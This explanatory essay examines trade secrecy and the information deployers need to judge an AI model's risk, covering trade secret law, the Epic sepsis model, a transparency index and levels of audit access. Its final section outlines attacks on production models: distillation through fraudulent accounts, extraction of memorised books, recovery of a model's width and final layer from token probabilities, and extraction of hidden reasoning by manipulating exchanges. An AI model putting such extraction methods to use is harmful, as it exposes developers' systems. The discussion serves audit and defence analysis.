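# Trade secrecy and the information deployers need to judge the risk of an AI model

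## What a trade secret is and why AI developers rely on it

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is not generally known, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Traditional examples are recipes, customer lists and manufacturing processes. In artificial intelligence, the holders are mostly developers, the companies that train models. Their secrets include much of what an outsider would want to know before trusting a model, such as its training data, training methods and detailed test results.

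Most organisations that use an AI model did not train it. A hospital or bank that uses another company's model in its service is a deployer, and it answers to its patients or customers for what the model does. It needs evidence to judge the model's risk, but the developer holds most of that evidence and has commercial and other reasons not to share it.

### The legal test

A company can hold a trade secret without anyone granting it. The company keeps the information secret, and if a dispute reaches court, the court decides whether the information qualified. In suits under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, American federal courts use the definition in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021). Almost any business, scientific or technical information can count, in any form, on two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and the information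 must derive "independent economic value, actual or potential, from not being generally known" to other people who could profit from it and could not readily work it out by proper means. Before 2016, that clause referred to "the public". The test now depends, in effect, on what rivals know, so a fact that everyone in the trade knows does not qualify even if ordinary people have never heard of it.

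The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) sets much the same three-part test: secrecy, commercial value because of the secrecy, and reasonable steps to preserve it. Under the directive, information can be secret "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", even if the components are not. A developer that gathered all its training data from the open web may therefore still have a secret in the selection, filtering and proportions of that data.

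Both laws forbid theft, espionage and breach of confidence, but they deliberately allow a competitor to discover the same thing independently or to reverse engineer a product it acquired lawfully. Contracts can prohibit reverse engineering. Rutgers Law, describing work by the law professor Camilla Hrdy, reports that companies such as OpenAI make users accept terms that limit it. In Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), Hrdy calls it a legal puzzle how a company can keep a technology secret while selling it to the public. Developers of closed models can do so partly because customers send questions over the internet and receive answers but never the model itself, and partly because the terms of use restrict what customers may do. A deployer that wants to probe a model to learn how it works should therefore check the terms it has agreed to.

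In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide test data, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that when the holder of a trade secret discloses it to people who have no obligation to keep it confidential, "his property right is extinguished". IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) describes a recent example, Trinidad v. OpenAI. The plaintiff had used ChatGPT to create the frameworks she claimed as secrets, and the court dismissed her trade secret claims because she had voluntarily disclosed the material to OpenAI.

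The holder of a trade secret can reveal it in confidence to employees or licensees without losing protection, as the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp* (1974). Disclosure can therefore preserve or end a trade secret, depending on whether the recipient owes a duty of confidence, but debates about AI transparency often fail to distinguish the two cases. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the EU's AI Act has this problem because it doesn't separate publication from confidential disclosure to a regulator.

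A patent gives an inventor the right to stop everyone else, including independent inventors, from making or using the invention for a fixed term (seventeen years from grant at the time of Kewanee, now twenty from filing). In return, the inventor must publish a description full enough for a skilled person to make and use the invention. A trade secret has no fixed term and requires no publication, but it gives no protection against someone who independently discovers the same thing.

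Trade secrecy often suits AI developers better than patents. A patent on a training method would be hard to enforce against a rival that trains its models in private. The lawyer Gatto adds in *Can You Keep an AI Secret* that decisions of the US patent and copyright offices limit protection for what AI systems produce. *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* concludes that an invention made with little or no human involvement enters the public domain unless it qualifies as a trade secret.

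### Who holds what

Suppose a hospital buys a program that drafts discharge letters. A developer trained the underlying model, a software company built the program on top of it, and the hospital is the deployer. The next parties are an auditor, if anyone hires one to check the system against a set standard, then a regulator, then the public.

The developer starts with nearly everything. Kilic (2024), in *Into Uncharted Waters*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists algorithms, training data and infrastructure among the things that leading developers treat as proprietary. In practice the typical secrets are these:

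- the training data, with the records of where it came from and what the developer removed;
- the training methods, including the experiments that failed;
- the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, which let whoever has them run and alter it;
- the details of evaluations: the test questions, the number of attempts and the raw transcripts, as opposed to the headline score;
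- the amount and kind of computing power, from which a rival could estimate costs and guess at methods.

The software company adds its own instructions, data and logs. The hospital knows what neither supplier does, such as which patients the letters concern and who reads them before they go out. An auditor usually sees what its contract allows. A regulator sees what it can legally demand and has the staff to read. The public sees what the developer chooses or has to publish, chiefly the system card, in which the developer reports a model's tests, limits and safeguards. Each party can pass on only what it has received, so the software company may not know the answers to the hospital's questions.

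### The buyer's problem

Secrecy also makes information harder to trade. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that a buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he "has in effect acquired it without cost". A seller who wants to be paid therefore has to withhold the information, and the buyer must decide what to offer without knowing its value.

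Arrow saw that property rights in the use of information would remove the problem, but doubted that any law could make those rights complete. Using information productively reveals some of it, employees carry it to other firms, and it is hard to distinguish one item of information from similar ones. Buyers therefore rely on rough measures of value, such as the past average for that class of information.

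A deployer is in a similar position. It wants to buy the use of a model, not the training recipe, but to decide whether the model is fit for discharge letters it would like to see training data and test records. Some of those would also help a competitor, and the deployer might read them and then buy elsewhere. The usual solution is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which the recipient promises not to pass the information on. How well this works depends largely on whether the developer can detect and prove a breach. Without an NDA, the deployer does what Arrow predicted and relies on averages, judging the model by the developer's reputation, the previous model and the published scores. These are sensible guides to a typical model from that company, but poor guides to whether this one confuses two drugs with similar names.

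Leppälä (2013) disputes part of this in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, arguing that a buyer can know in advance whether information is relevant, but may doubt whether the seller is capable of acquiring it and reliable in disclosing it. That seems close to the deployer's situation. The hospital knows that it wants the error rate on drug names, but not whether the developer measured it competently or would report a bad figure. An independent check may do more to resolve that doubt than another document from the developer.

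### The developers' case

The first argument for trade secrecy is that it protects investment in research. A company that pays for research has to earn the money back before others copy the result, and the European Union directive rests on the premise that misappropriation deprives the company of "first-mover returns" and so discourages the research. Arrow likewise expected a free market to invest too little in invention, because inventors cannot capture the full value of what they find. But he argued in the same essay that once knowledge exists, society gains most when everyone can use it for the cost of transmitting it. Any contribution secrecy makes to financing research therefore comes from restricting the use of the results.

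The facts of Kewanee show how fast a company can lose a lead. Harshaw, a chemical company, began research on radiation-detecting crystals in 1949. By 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it could grow one seventeen inches across, which nobody had done before. Former employees were behind a competitor, Bicron, which was formed in August 1969 and had grown a seventeen-inch crystal by April 1970. The trial court barred Bicron from using 20 of the 40 trade secrets Harshaw had claimed.

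AI developers have more to fear than Harshaw had, because model weights are a file, and someone who copies it doesn't have to spend eight months growing crystals. A rival may also try to learn from a model's answers without copying the weights. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its models, Rutgers Law reported an academic discussion in February 2025 about whether DeepSeek had broken OpenAI's terms of use or taken OpenAI's secrets. The participants treated this as a hypothesis, and the facts were still unknown.

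Theft and espionage are a more serious concern because a court can award money after a leak but cannot make competitors forget what they learned. This point appears in the preamble to the European Union directive, which also lists outsourcing and longer supply chains as things that raise the risk. Deployers and auditors are part of that longer chain, so a developer may hesitate to send them sensitive files even if it has no defect to hide.

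In Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, attorneys say that fierce competition for AI engineers has led companies to bring trade secret suits against competitors and former employees. The law tries to separate the general skill that workers may take with them from the employer's secrets. Those secrets can include facts that an employee has merely memorised, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*, so leaving without documents is not a complete defence.

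The last argument for trade secret law gets less attention and favours deployers. In Kewanee the justices asked what companies would do without it, and concluded that they would confide in fewer employees, spend more on guards and locks, and refuse to license their processes to manufacturers they could not bind to secrecy. Small companies would suffer most. On this view, a developer can safely show confidential information to a customer only because the law protects it.

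These arguments are strong for weights and training methods, because a copy gives a rival the product or the means to make it. They are weaker for a model's failure rate, which a rival could quote in a sales pitch but could hardly use to build anything. The American definition depends on economic value that others could obtain from the information, so it fits a failure rate awkwardly. Under the preamble to the European directive, which is broader, information has commercial value if its disclosure would harm the holder's business or financial interests, as disclosure of an embarrassing test result might well do.

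### Other reasons to withhold

Developers also withhold information for reasons unrelated to competition, and they may call all of it "proprietary". A deployer whose request is refused should ask which reason applies, because the way to get around the refusal depends on the reason.

A transcript that shows exactly how a tester got a model to help with a weapon would be just as dangerous if the reader were not a competitor, so a promise not to compete doesn't prevent the harm. The developer can vet the readers, or it can leave out the method and tell the deployer that the weakness exists, how often testers triggered it and what now blocks it.

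Privacy is a separate matter from trade secrecy because it protects the people whose information is in the data, rather than the developer. If training data contains medical records or private messages, the developer cannot waive those people's rights, and an NDA between two companies does not supply their consent. Summary statistics may be enough for the deployer. Where they aren't, an inspector can examine the data in a controlled setting and take out only the findings.

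Licences with data suppliers raise a third problem. A publisher that sells its archive to a developer may insist that the terms, or even the sale, stay confidential. Under the European Union directive, disclosing a trade secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement is unlawful, so the developer may be unable to disclose this information even if it wants to. The supplier can consent to disclosure, or the developer can negotiate a less restrictive clause in its next licence. EU or national law can go further and require disclosure, which the directive then treats as lawful.

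### Are the claims too broad?

Kilic argues that they are. American law once described a trade secret as a process or device in continuous use in a business. The term now covers nearly any valuable information, and companies have taken advantage of the broader definition. In Texas, between April 2011 and December 2012, fracking companies claimed trade secret or proprietary protection 10,120 times in reports on 12,140 operations. Lyft went to court to keep Seattle from releasing figures on the zip codes where its rides began and ended.

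Kilic describes how Idaho introduced software in 2011 to set home-care budgets for people with developmental disabilities. Many lost 20 to 30 percent of their care hours, and officials refused to explain the calculation, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union sued on behalf of 4,000 residents and obtained the system by court order. It was a set of formulas in an Excel spreadsheet that the state had written itself and not properly validated. The court found the results so unreliable that they arbitrarily deprived people of their budgets.

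Kilic wants legislatures to write public-interest exceptions into trade secret law, partly on the European model, which already excuses disclosures that reveal wrongdoing. Her examples support stricter use of the existing test by courts at least as well. No competitor stood to gain from Idaho's spreadsheet, so a stricter court could have rejected the claim under that test. Exceptions are needed for harder cases, where the secret is real but the public needs the information anyway. For large language models, the paper describes developers' habits in general but doesn't analyze a specific case. In the United States, such exceptions would also face the argument that forced publication takes a company's property without compensation.

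In *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, Keller and Aplin (2026) also accept that the public has a right to know about AI systems, but they oppose carve-outs from trade secret law, which they expect to bring "uncertainty, over-inclusion and ineffectiveness". They would rather give third parties a role in AI transparency and have stewards act for the public interest. The European record lends some support to their worry about uncertainty. Kilic herself cites earlier work by Aplin on how member states had implemented the directive's exceptions differently, leaving the law unclear.

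Other scholars doubt that the only choice is between full secrecy and full disclosure. Levine, in *Trade Secrets with Secrets*, argues that, unlike disclosing a fracking formula, disclosing trade secret information about an AI system need not reveal its inner workings, so an intermediate degree of openness is possible. Villasenor, in *Artificial Intelligence, Trade Secrets, and the Challenge of Transparency*, also opposes the broadest claims to secrecy and looks for disclosures that satisfy regulators and leave the developer's intellectual property intact.

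Whichever rule a legislature picks, somebody has to apply it to information that is still secret. Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan (2025), in *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox*, think this is the root problem, because it is very hard to know whether a secret deserves protection without first revealing it. They see no politically feasible general solution and settle for limits specific to each context. Unlike the public, a deployer is a paying customer that can sign an NDA, so it can ask to see a secret without asking the developer to make it public.

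## What a deployer needs to know and what developers publish

A deployer that has signed an NDA still has to decide what to ask for. A developer can easily refuse a request for "the training data" because it is so broad, and few deployers could do much with the data anyway. It is better to ask for what the deployment decision requires. A hospital about to switch on a model needs to know whether the model works on its patients, whether the published scores are meaningful, what has gone wrong in testing, whether an update has changed anything, and which safeguards will hold. The developer has a fairly specific fact relevant to each question, though the deployer can answer some of the questions through its own testing.

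| The deployer's question | The fact the developer holds | What the deployer's own testing can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model work on my population? | Who was in the test population, how common the condition was, and what counted as a correct answer | Most of it, if the deployer has records of real outcomes |
| Were the test items in the training data? | The measured overlap between test and training data | Not whether the published score is inflated, but a fresh private test makes that score matter less |
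| Which failures did testers find? | The full test records, including failures the developer fixed or thought minor | Common failures, but seldom the rare ones |
| What changed in the last update? | The list of changes, with results from before and after | Whether answers changed on the deployer's own cases, but not why |
| Which safeguards can I rely on? | How often each safeguard failed under attack, and which products include it | Ordinary misuse, but not a skilled and patient attacker |

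Rare failures are the hardest for a deployer to find in its own tests. Suppose a model confuses two drugs in one discharge letter out of 10,000. A hospital that checks 1,000 letters has about a 90% chance of seeing no such error, and it would have to check about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The developer has usually run many more tests and hears from many customers, so it may already know about the problem.

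### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys an alert for a dangerous infection. The developer reports a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that the alert flags 80 of every 100 infected patients, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it leaves 90 of every 100 uninfected patients unflagged. In the developer's test, 20% of the patients were infected. At that rate, 200 of every 1,000 patients have the infection, and the alert flags 160 of them. It also flags 80 of the 800 uninfected patients, so 160 of the 240 alerts, or 67%, are correct.

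At the hospital that bought the alert, only 2% of patients have the infection. Out of 1,000 patients, 20 are infected and the alert flags 16. It also flags 98 of the other 980. Now 16 of 114 alerts are right, which is 14%, or one in seven. The general formula for the share of correct alerts is

sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. With this alert, more than half of the warnings are right only where prevalence is above one in nine.

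If the developer discloses the sensitivity and specificity, the hospital can do this calculation itself, because it knows its own infection rate. But the result is only reliable if the 80% and 90% figures hold for the hospital's patients. Sensitivity tends to look better when the infected patients in the test were obviously ill, and specificity gets worse when uninfected patients have other illnesses that resemble the infection. The hospital therefore also needs the developer to disclose the make-up of the test population. A one-page description of the test patients would be enough, without the weights or the training data, and it is hard to see what a competitor could build from it.

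### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Epic Systems makes electronic record software that runs in more than half of the country's hospitals and health systems, and it included a proprietary sepsis model in the software. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, which Epic had developed on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems.

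In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they called the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model, in JAMA Internal Medicine. They compared the model's scores with the records of 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Epic's internal documents and related reports gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, but the Michigan team measured 0.63.

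At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays and still missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so clinicians would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis (7% of cases) who had not received timely antibiotics, the group an early warning could have helped most. Epic viewed that number more favourably in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, pointing out that staff might otherwise have missed these patients.

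Epic also objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to catch more cases, and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but, as Epic accepted, would have missed more patients. It could not have improved the AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

Most of the gap between the two sets of figures came from the definition of sepsis. As Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at about the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition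 closer to that of the federal health agencies and discarded scores that came after treatment had begun. Singh added that Epic wasn't wrong in its own analysis, but a hospital that saw only the AUC couldn't tell that the two sides had measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), researchers suspected that some of the health data the model used already reflected clinicians' suspicions of sepsis.

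It is less clear that trade secrecy was to blame. The researchers complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Epic replied that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, and that customers could read the accuracy figures and training information on its website for users. If so, customers had more information than most users of a large language model get today. They lacked an independent check, which the Michigan team supplied using its own patients' records, without further disclosure from Epic.

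Results elsewhere varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined outside tests of the model and found an AUC of 0.65, while *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 patient encounters, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Sepsis may be harder to detect in patients who are already very sick.

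Epic released a second version in 2022, which replaced the original formula with a different type of model and adopted Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic also began to recommend that each hospital train the model on its own data before using it. If Epic's account is right, the Michigan study did not prompt this work. The company told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that development began in February 2021, four months before the study appeared.

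Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. It had AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Epic's own figures for the new version were 0.83 to 0.86, which the researchers cite from a video meeting with two people at the company. All four health systems had tuned the new model on their own past patients, so the study doesn't show how it performs without tuning. False alarms are still common, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed in the next 12 hours.

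The study also shows why a hospital can't rely on the arithmetic of the invented example alone. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 2.2% of encounters involved sepsis, and 20% of flagged patients had it. At Michigan, 5.9% of encounters involved sepsis, but only 13% of flagged patients had it. With the same specificity at both hospitals, the formula would give a higher share at Michigan, but specificity differed. When the researchers set each hospital's threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases, specificity was 96% at MetroHealth and 83% at Michigan, a specialist centre with more complex patients. The score needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a threshold copied from another hospital could be badly wrong.

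Hospitals can therefore validate a sepsis tool on their own patients, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install these tools without doing so. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### What developers of general-purpose models publish

The sepsis model gives one score for one condition, and a hospital can later compare that score with what happened to the patient. A program that drafts discharge letters can go wrong in many more ways. Doctors and researchers from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente warned in an editorial published with the 2021 study that hospitals might be unable to validate more complex tools locally. According to Fierce Healthcare, they concluded that more of the responsibility would fall on developers, who would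 have to publish how their models performed and in what settings, or supply code and data on request.

The fullest record of what developers publish is an annual index, hosted at Stanford University, of companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a company one point for each indicator on which it had publicly disclosed enough. Of the 100 indicators, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its tests, and 36 cover its use. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public material.

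The index covers test contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data. Developers measure their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are on the open web, where developers also collect much of their training text. If the questions and answers were in the training data, the model can recall them, and its score will overstate how well it handles new questions. A developer can search its training data for the test items and report how many it found. An outsider without that data can do little more than look for signs of contamination in the model's answers. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published results on their models' capabilities, but none adequately disclosed the overlap between training and test data.

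Developers more likely leave this gap for commercial reasons than to protect trade secrets. High scores help sell a model, and a developer that published a reason to discount its own score would look worse than a rival that published none. Trade secrecy is a weak explanation because a competitor could learn almost nothing about the rest of the data from an overlap percentage.

A deployer can partly avoid the problem by writing its own test from material that has never been online, such as old discharge letters and doctors' corrections to them. It should first remove the patients' details and check whether the developer trains on customers' inputs, because that may contaminate the test after its first use.

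Developers publish less about failures than about capabilities. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and reported the results when the model came out, and only IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies fear liability, since a customer harmed by a risk they had reported might sue. This motive differs from protecting secrets from competitors, and an NDA may not remove it, because the customer who signs the NDA is also the one who might sue.

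All 13 companies publish a log of changes to their models, but at least six, including Amazon and Meta, don't publish a versioning protocol, the rules for identifying versions and retiring old ones. In 2024 Amazon promised to notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch, and it warned that performance might change. But in 2025 it stated that it did not publicly disclose versioning protocols for its newer Nova models, although its cloud service still labels each model with its life-cycle stage. A deployer can protect itself to some extent by keeping a few hundred cases with known answers and running them again after every update, or on a schedule if it might not hear about updates.

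Eight companies list the safeguards they add after the main training, and five of those match each safeguard to a risk. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI also publish measurements of how well their safeguards work, but no company publishes enough for outsiders to repeat the measurements. The deployer also needs to know where each safeguard operates, because a filter in the developer's own chat app may not be present when a software company connects to the same model directly.

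### The scores

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. That drop overstates the change, because 55 of the indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. The researchers also raised the standard for several others and scored some companies for the first time. Still, scores fell for seven of the nine companies assessed in both years, and some companies withdrew information they had published. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 that it trained on 1.2 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI had identified Microsoft as the supplier of its computing power but stopped naming a supplier.

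The spread between companies is very wide:

| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| Meta | 31 |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | 29 on average |
| Mistral | 18 |
| xAI and Midjourney | 14 each |

These scores are for each company's leading model as of May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) presents the December 2025 paper as the current edition, and a search in early December 2026 found no newer one.

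Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, including its size, languages and subject matter. They scored 15% on average for this subject, and eight of the 13 scored nothing. They averaged 25% on data about how people use the models, 26% on computing power and 29% on the models' impact. They scored much higher on their acceptable-use rules (69%) and on the protections they offer to companies that build on their models (75%).

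The total score is a poor guide for a deployer choosing a supplier. The index serves researchers, policymakers and the public as well as customers, so it gives points for disclosing things like water use and the company's organisation chart. Companies can rank in the opposite order on risks and safeguards, which matter more to a hospital. Writer scored 72 overall and OpenAI 35, but OpenAI scored 60% on risks and 80% on protections built into the model, while Writer scored 40% on both.

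A model with open weights, which anyone can download, is not necessarily well documented either. The five companies in the index whose leading models have open weights scored higher on average than the eight others, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the difference. The other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged about 30. Publishing the weights earns one of the 100 points directly. The weights do not come with a list of the training documents or a record of the developer's tests, and nobody can simply read that information off the weights. Open weights do help with updates, because a deployer with its own copy can keep using the same version for as long as it likes.

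The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues think business customers create an incentive for transparency because they take on some of the model's risk and look for assurances before buying. Amazon, which the researchers also count as business-focused, is an exception, with a score of 39. But if the explanation is broadly right, deployers have some bargaining power when they ask for these facts together.

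### True, useful or merely missing

The index records whether a company has disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is true. The scorers compare each statement with the indicator's definition, but they don't audit the company's records. When Writer reports that its model cost $7 million to $8 million, an outsider can't easily check the figure.

A true disclosure can also be of little use to a particular deployer. IBM reported a score of 0.81 for one of its models on a test of whether it leaks personal information, where higher is better. That is more than most companies publish, but a hospital would still not know how often the model might put one patient's details into another patient's letter. A company can sometimes earn the point without disclosing the information, by stating that it lacks the information and naming the party that has it, or generally by explaining that a contract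 prevents disclosure. This is fair to the company, but it gives the deployer at most the name of someone else to ask.

It is also hard to tell from a missing point whether the company is keeping the information secret or never recorded it. Anthropic gave the same reason for 27 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and withheld to protect its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google gave more specific reasons. It argued, for instance, that figures for computing power, combined with details of a model's design and training data, could help competitors work out its methods and attackers find weaknesses. Amazon acknowledged for 33 indicators that it did not publish the information.

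Neglect seems to explain part of the gap. One company declined to take part because its team was too busy to prepare a report. Companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled, although the companies that declined may be more secretive. After the researchers sent out the first scores, companies clarified or added to their disclosures, and the average score rose by almost ten points. The information they released after a few emails and calls was probably not a closely guarded secret.

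IBM, which scored 95, publishes nearly all of this and still sells models, which weakens any claim that disclosure is impossible. But the leading developers could lose more than IBM by disclosing as much. IBM put the cost of its model at about $10 million, and rivals have more to gain from the methods behind a far more expensive one.

Finally, the index covers only public information, and a paying customer may be able to get more. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that developers increasingly share information privately, and argues that this makes public reporting on the effects of their models more important. Private sharing may well be a loss for the public, but a deployer with a contract can sometimes get unpublished facts this way if it knows which ones to request.

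## What auditors can find at each level of access

Some of a deployer's questions can be answered only from the developer's records, but others can be answered by testing the model. What a tester finds depends on how much access the developer gives. An outside evaluator, a person or body other than the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's claims, rarely gets a copy of the model. It usually has structured access, which lets it use or test the model under set conditions without receiving a copy. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described this as an alternative to releasing models openly that would let people use a model's safe abilities while the developer kept the dangerous ones from general use. Anyone who pays to send questions to a closed model over the internet already has a basic kind of structured access, and evaluators often ask for more.

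### From outputs to weights

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the previous layer. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. At the end, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. The first four levels of access cover these steps in reverse order, and the fifth covers documentation.

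| What the evaluator gets | What it adds to an audit | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only: the model's answers to the evaluator's queries | Failures that the queries happen to trigger | The model's abilities, which a rival can imitate by training on the answers, and some memorised training text |
| Word probabilities: how likely the model rated each possible next token | More precise estimates from the same number of queries | Part of the design, such as the model's width |
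| Internal activations: the numbers in the hidden layers | Signs of behaviour that the answers do not reveal | More of the design, and possibly some weights |
| Weights, with the right to fine-tune (train the model further) | Abilities that safety training suppressed but did not remove | The whole product, if the evaluator can copy the file |
| Records, such as training data and internal test results | Causes of failures, and gaps in the developer's own tests | Methods of selecting data, and dangerous details in test transcripts |

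*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls the first level black-box access and full access to the weights and activations white-box access, with degrees of grey-box access between them. It calls access to records "outside-the-box" access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also uses the terms black-, grey- and white-box but sorts the methods differently. For example, it counts fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box access. A deployer reading an audit report should therefore look for a list of what the evaluator could do.

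An evaluator can run white-box tests without receiving a copy of the model's weights. It can send its test program to the developer, whose servers run it on the model and return the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access. They also describe a version in which the evaluator first develops its tests on a mock model that it can inspect freely.

Access to records also comes in degrees. For internal test results, Charnock and colleagues rank yes-or-no statements lowest, such as a developer's confirmation that its own tests did not contradict the evaluator's. The next level is a description of the methods and sample sizes, followed by the full reports and transcripts.

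### What developers risk

Outputs alone reveal a lot, because a competitor can train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Developers use it legitimately to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, a joint advisory from three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six Chinese companies and described such copying as the core of their development strategy.

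Models also repeat text they have memorised. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recovered training text from all four commercial models it tested, using only their outputs. It obtained nearly all of four books from one model, although most attempts recovered less than a tenth of the book.

Token probabilities can reveal a model's width, *h*, which often correlates with its overall size. The last step of the model multiplies the *h* activations of the final hidden layer by a table of weights to produce one score for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but *h* is usually only a few thousand, so the lists of scores can differ in only *h* independent ways, however varied the queries. Someone who collects more than *h* lists can find the width by counting how many are independent.

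Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to recover the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, in a mathematically equivalent form, for under $20. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered the width for under $200 and estimated that the full layer would cost under $2,000. The final layer is a small part of a model, but developers had withheld this kind of detail as commercially sensitive. OpenAI and Google later changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

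*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) shows that the same property lets an outsider detect certain kinds of update to a model. A developer that hides word probabilities to protect its design therefore also removes one way for deployers to notice unannounced changes.

The risk from deeper access is harder to measure. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which access to internals let outsiders reconstruct parts of a model. Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of the weights would do little harm, but that some combinations of weights and activations might let someone work out the rest of the weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 2024 survey, lists as an open question how each form of access affects the risk of theft. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to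 take know-how to a rival, because developers regularly recruit from one another.

Defences against copying can also make honest testing harder. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Evaluators use that text to tell whether a model could not do a task or merely refused, but it is also valuable to copiers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described people who had extracted hidden reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with its models, without breaking into any system. Two months later, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* set out several layers of defence. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that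 customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99%.

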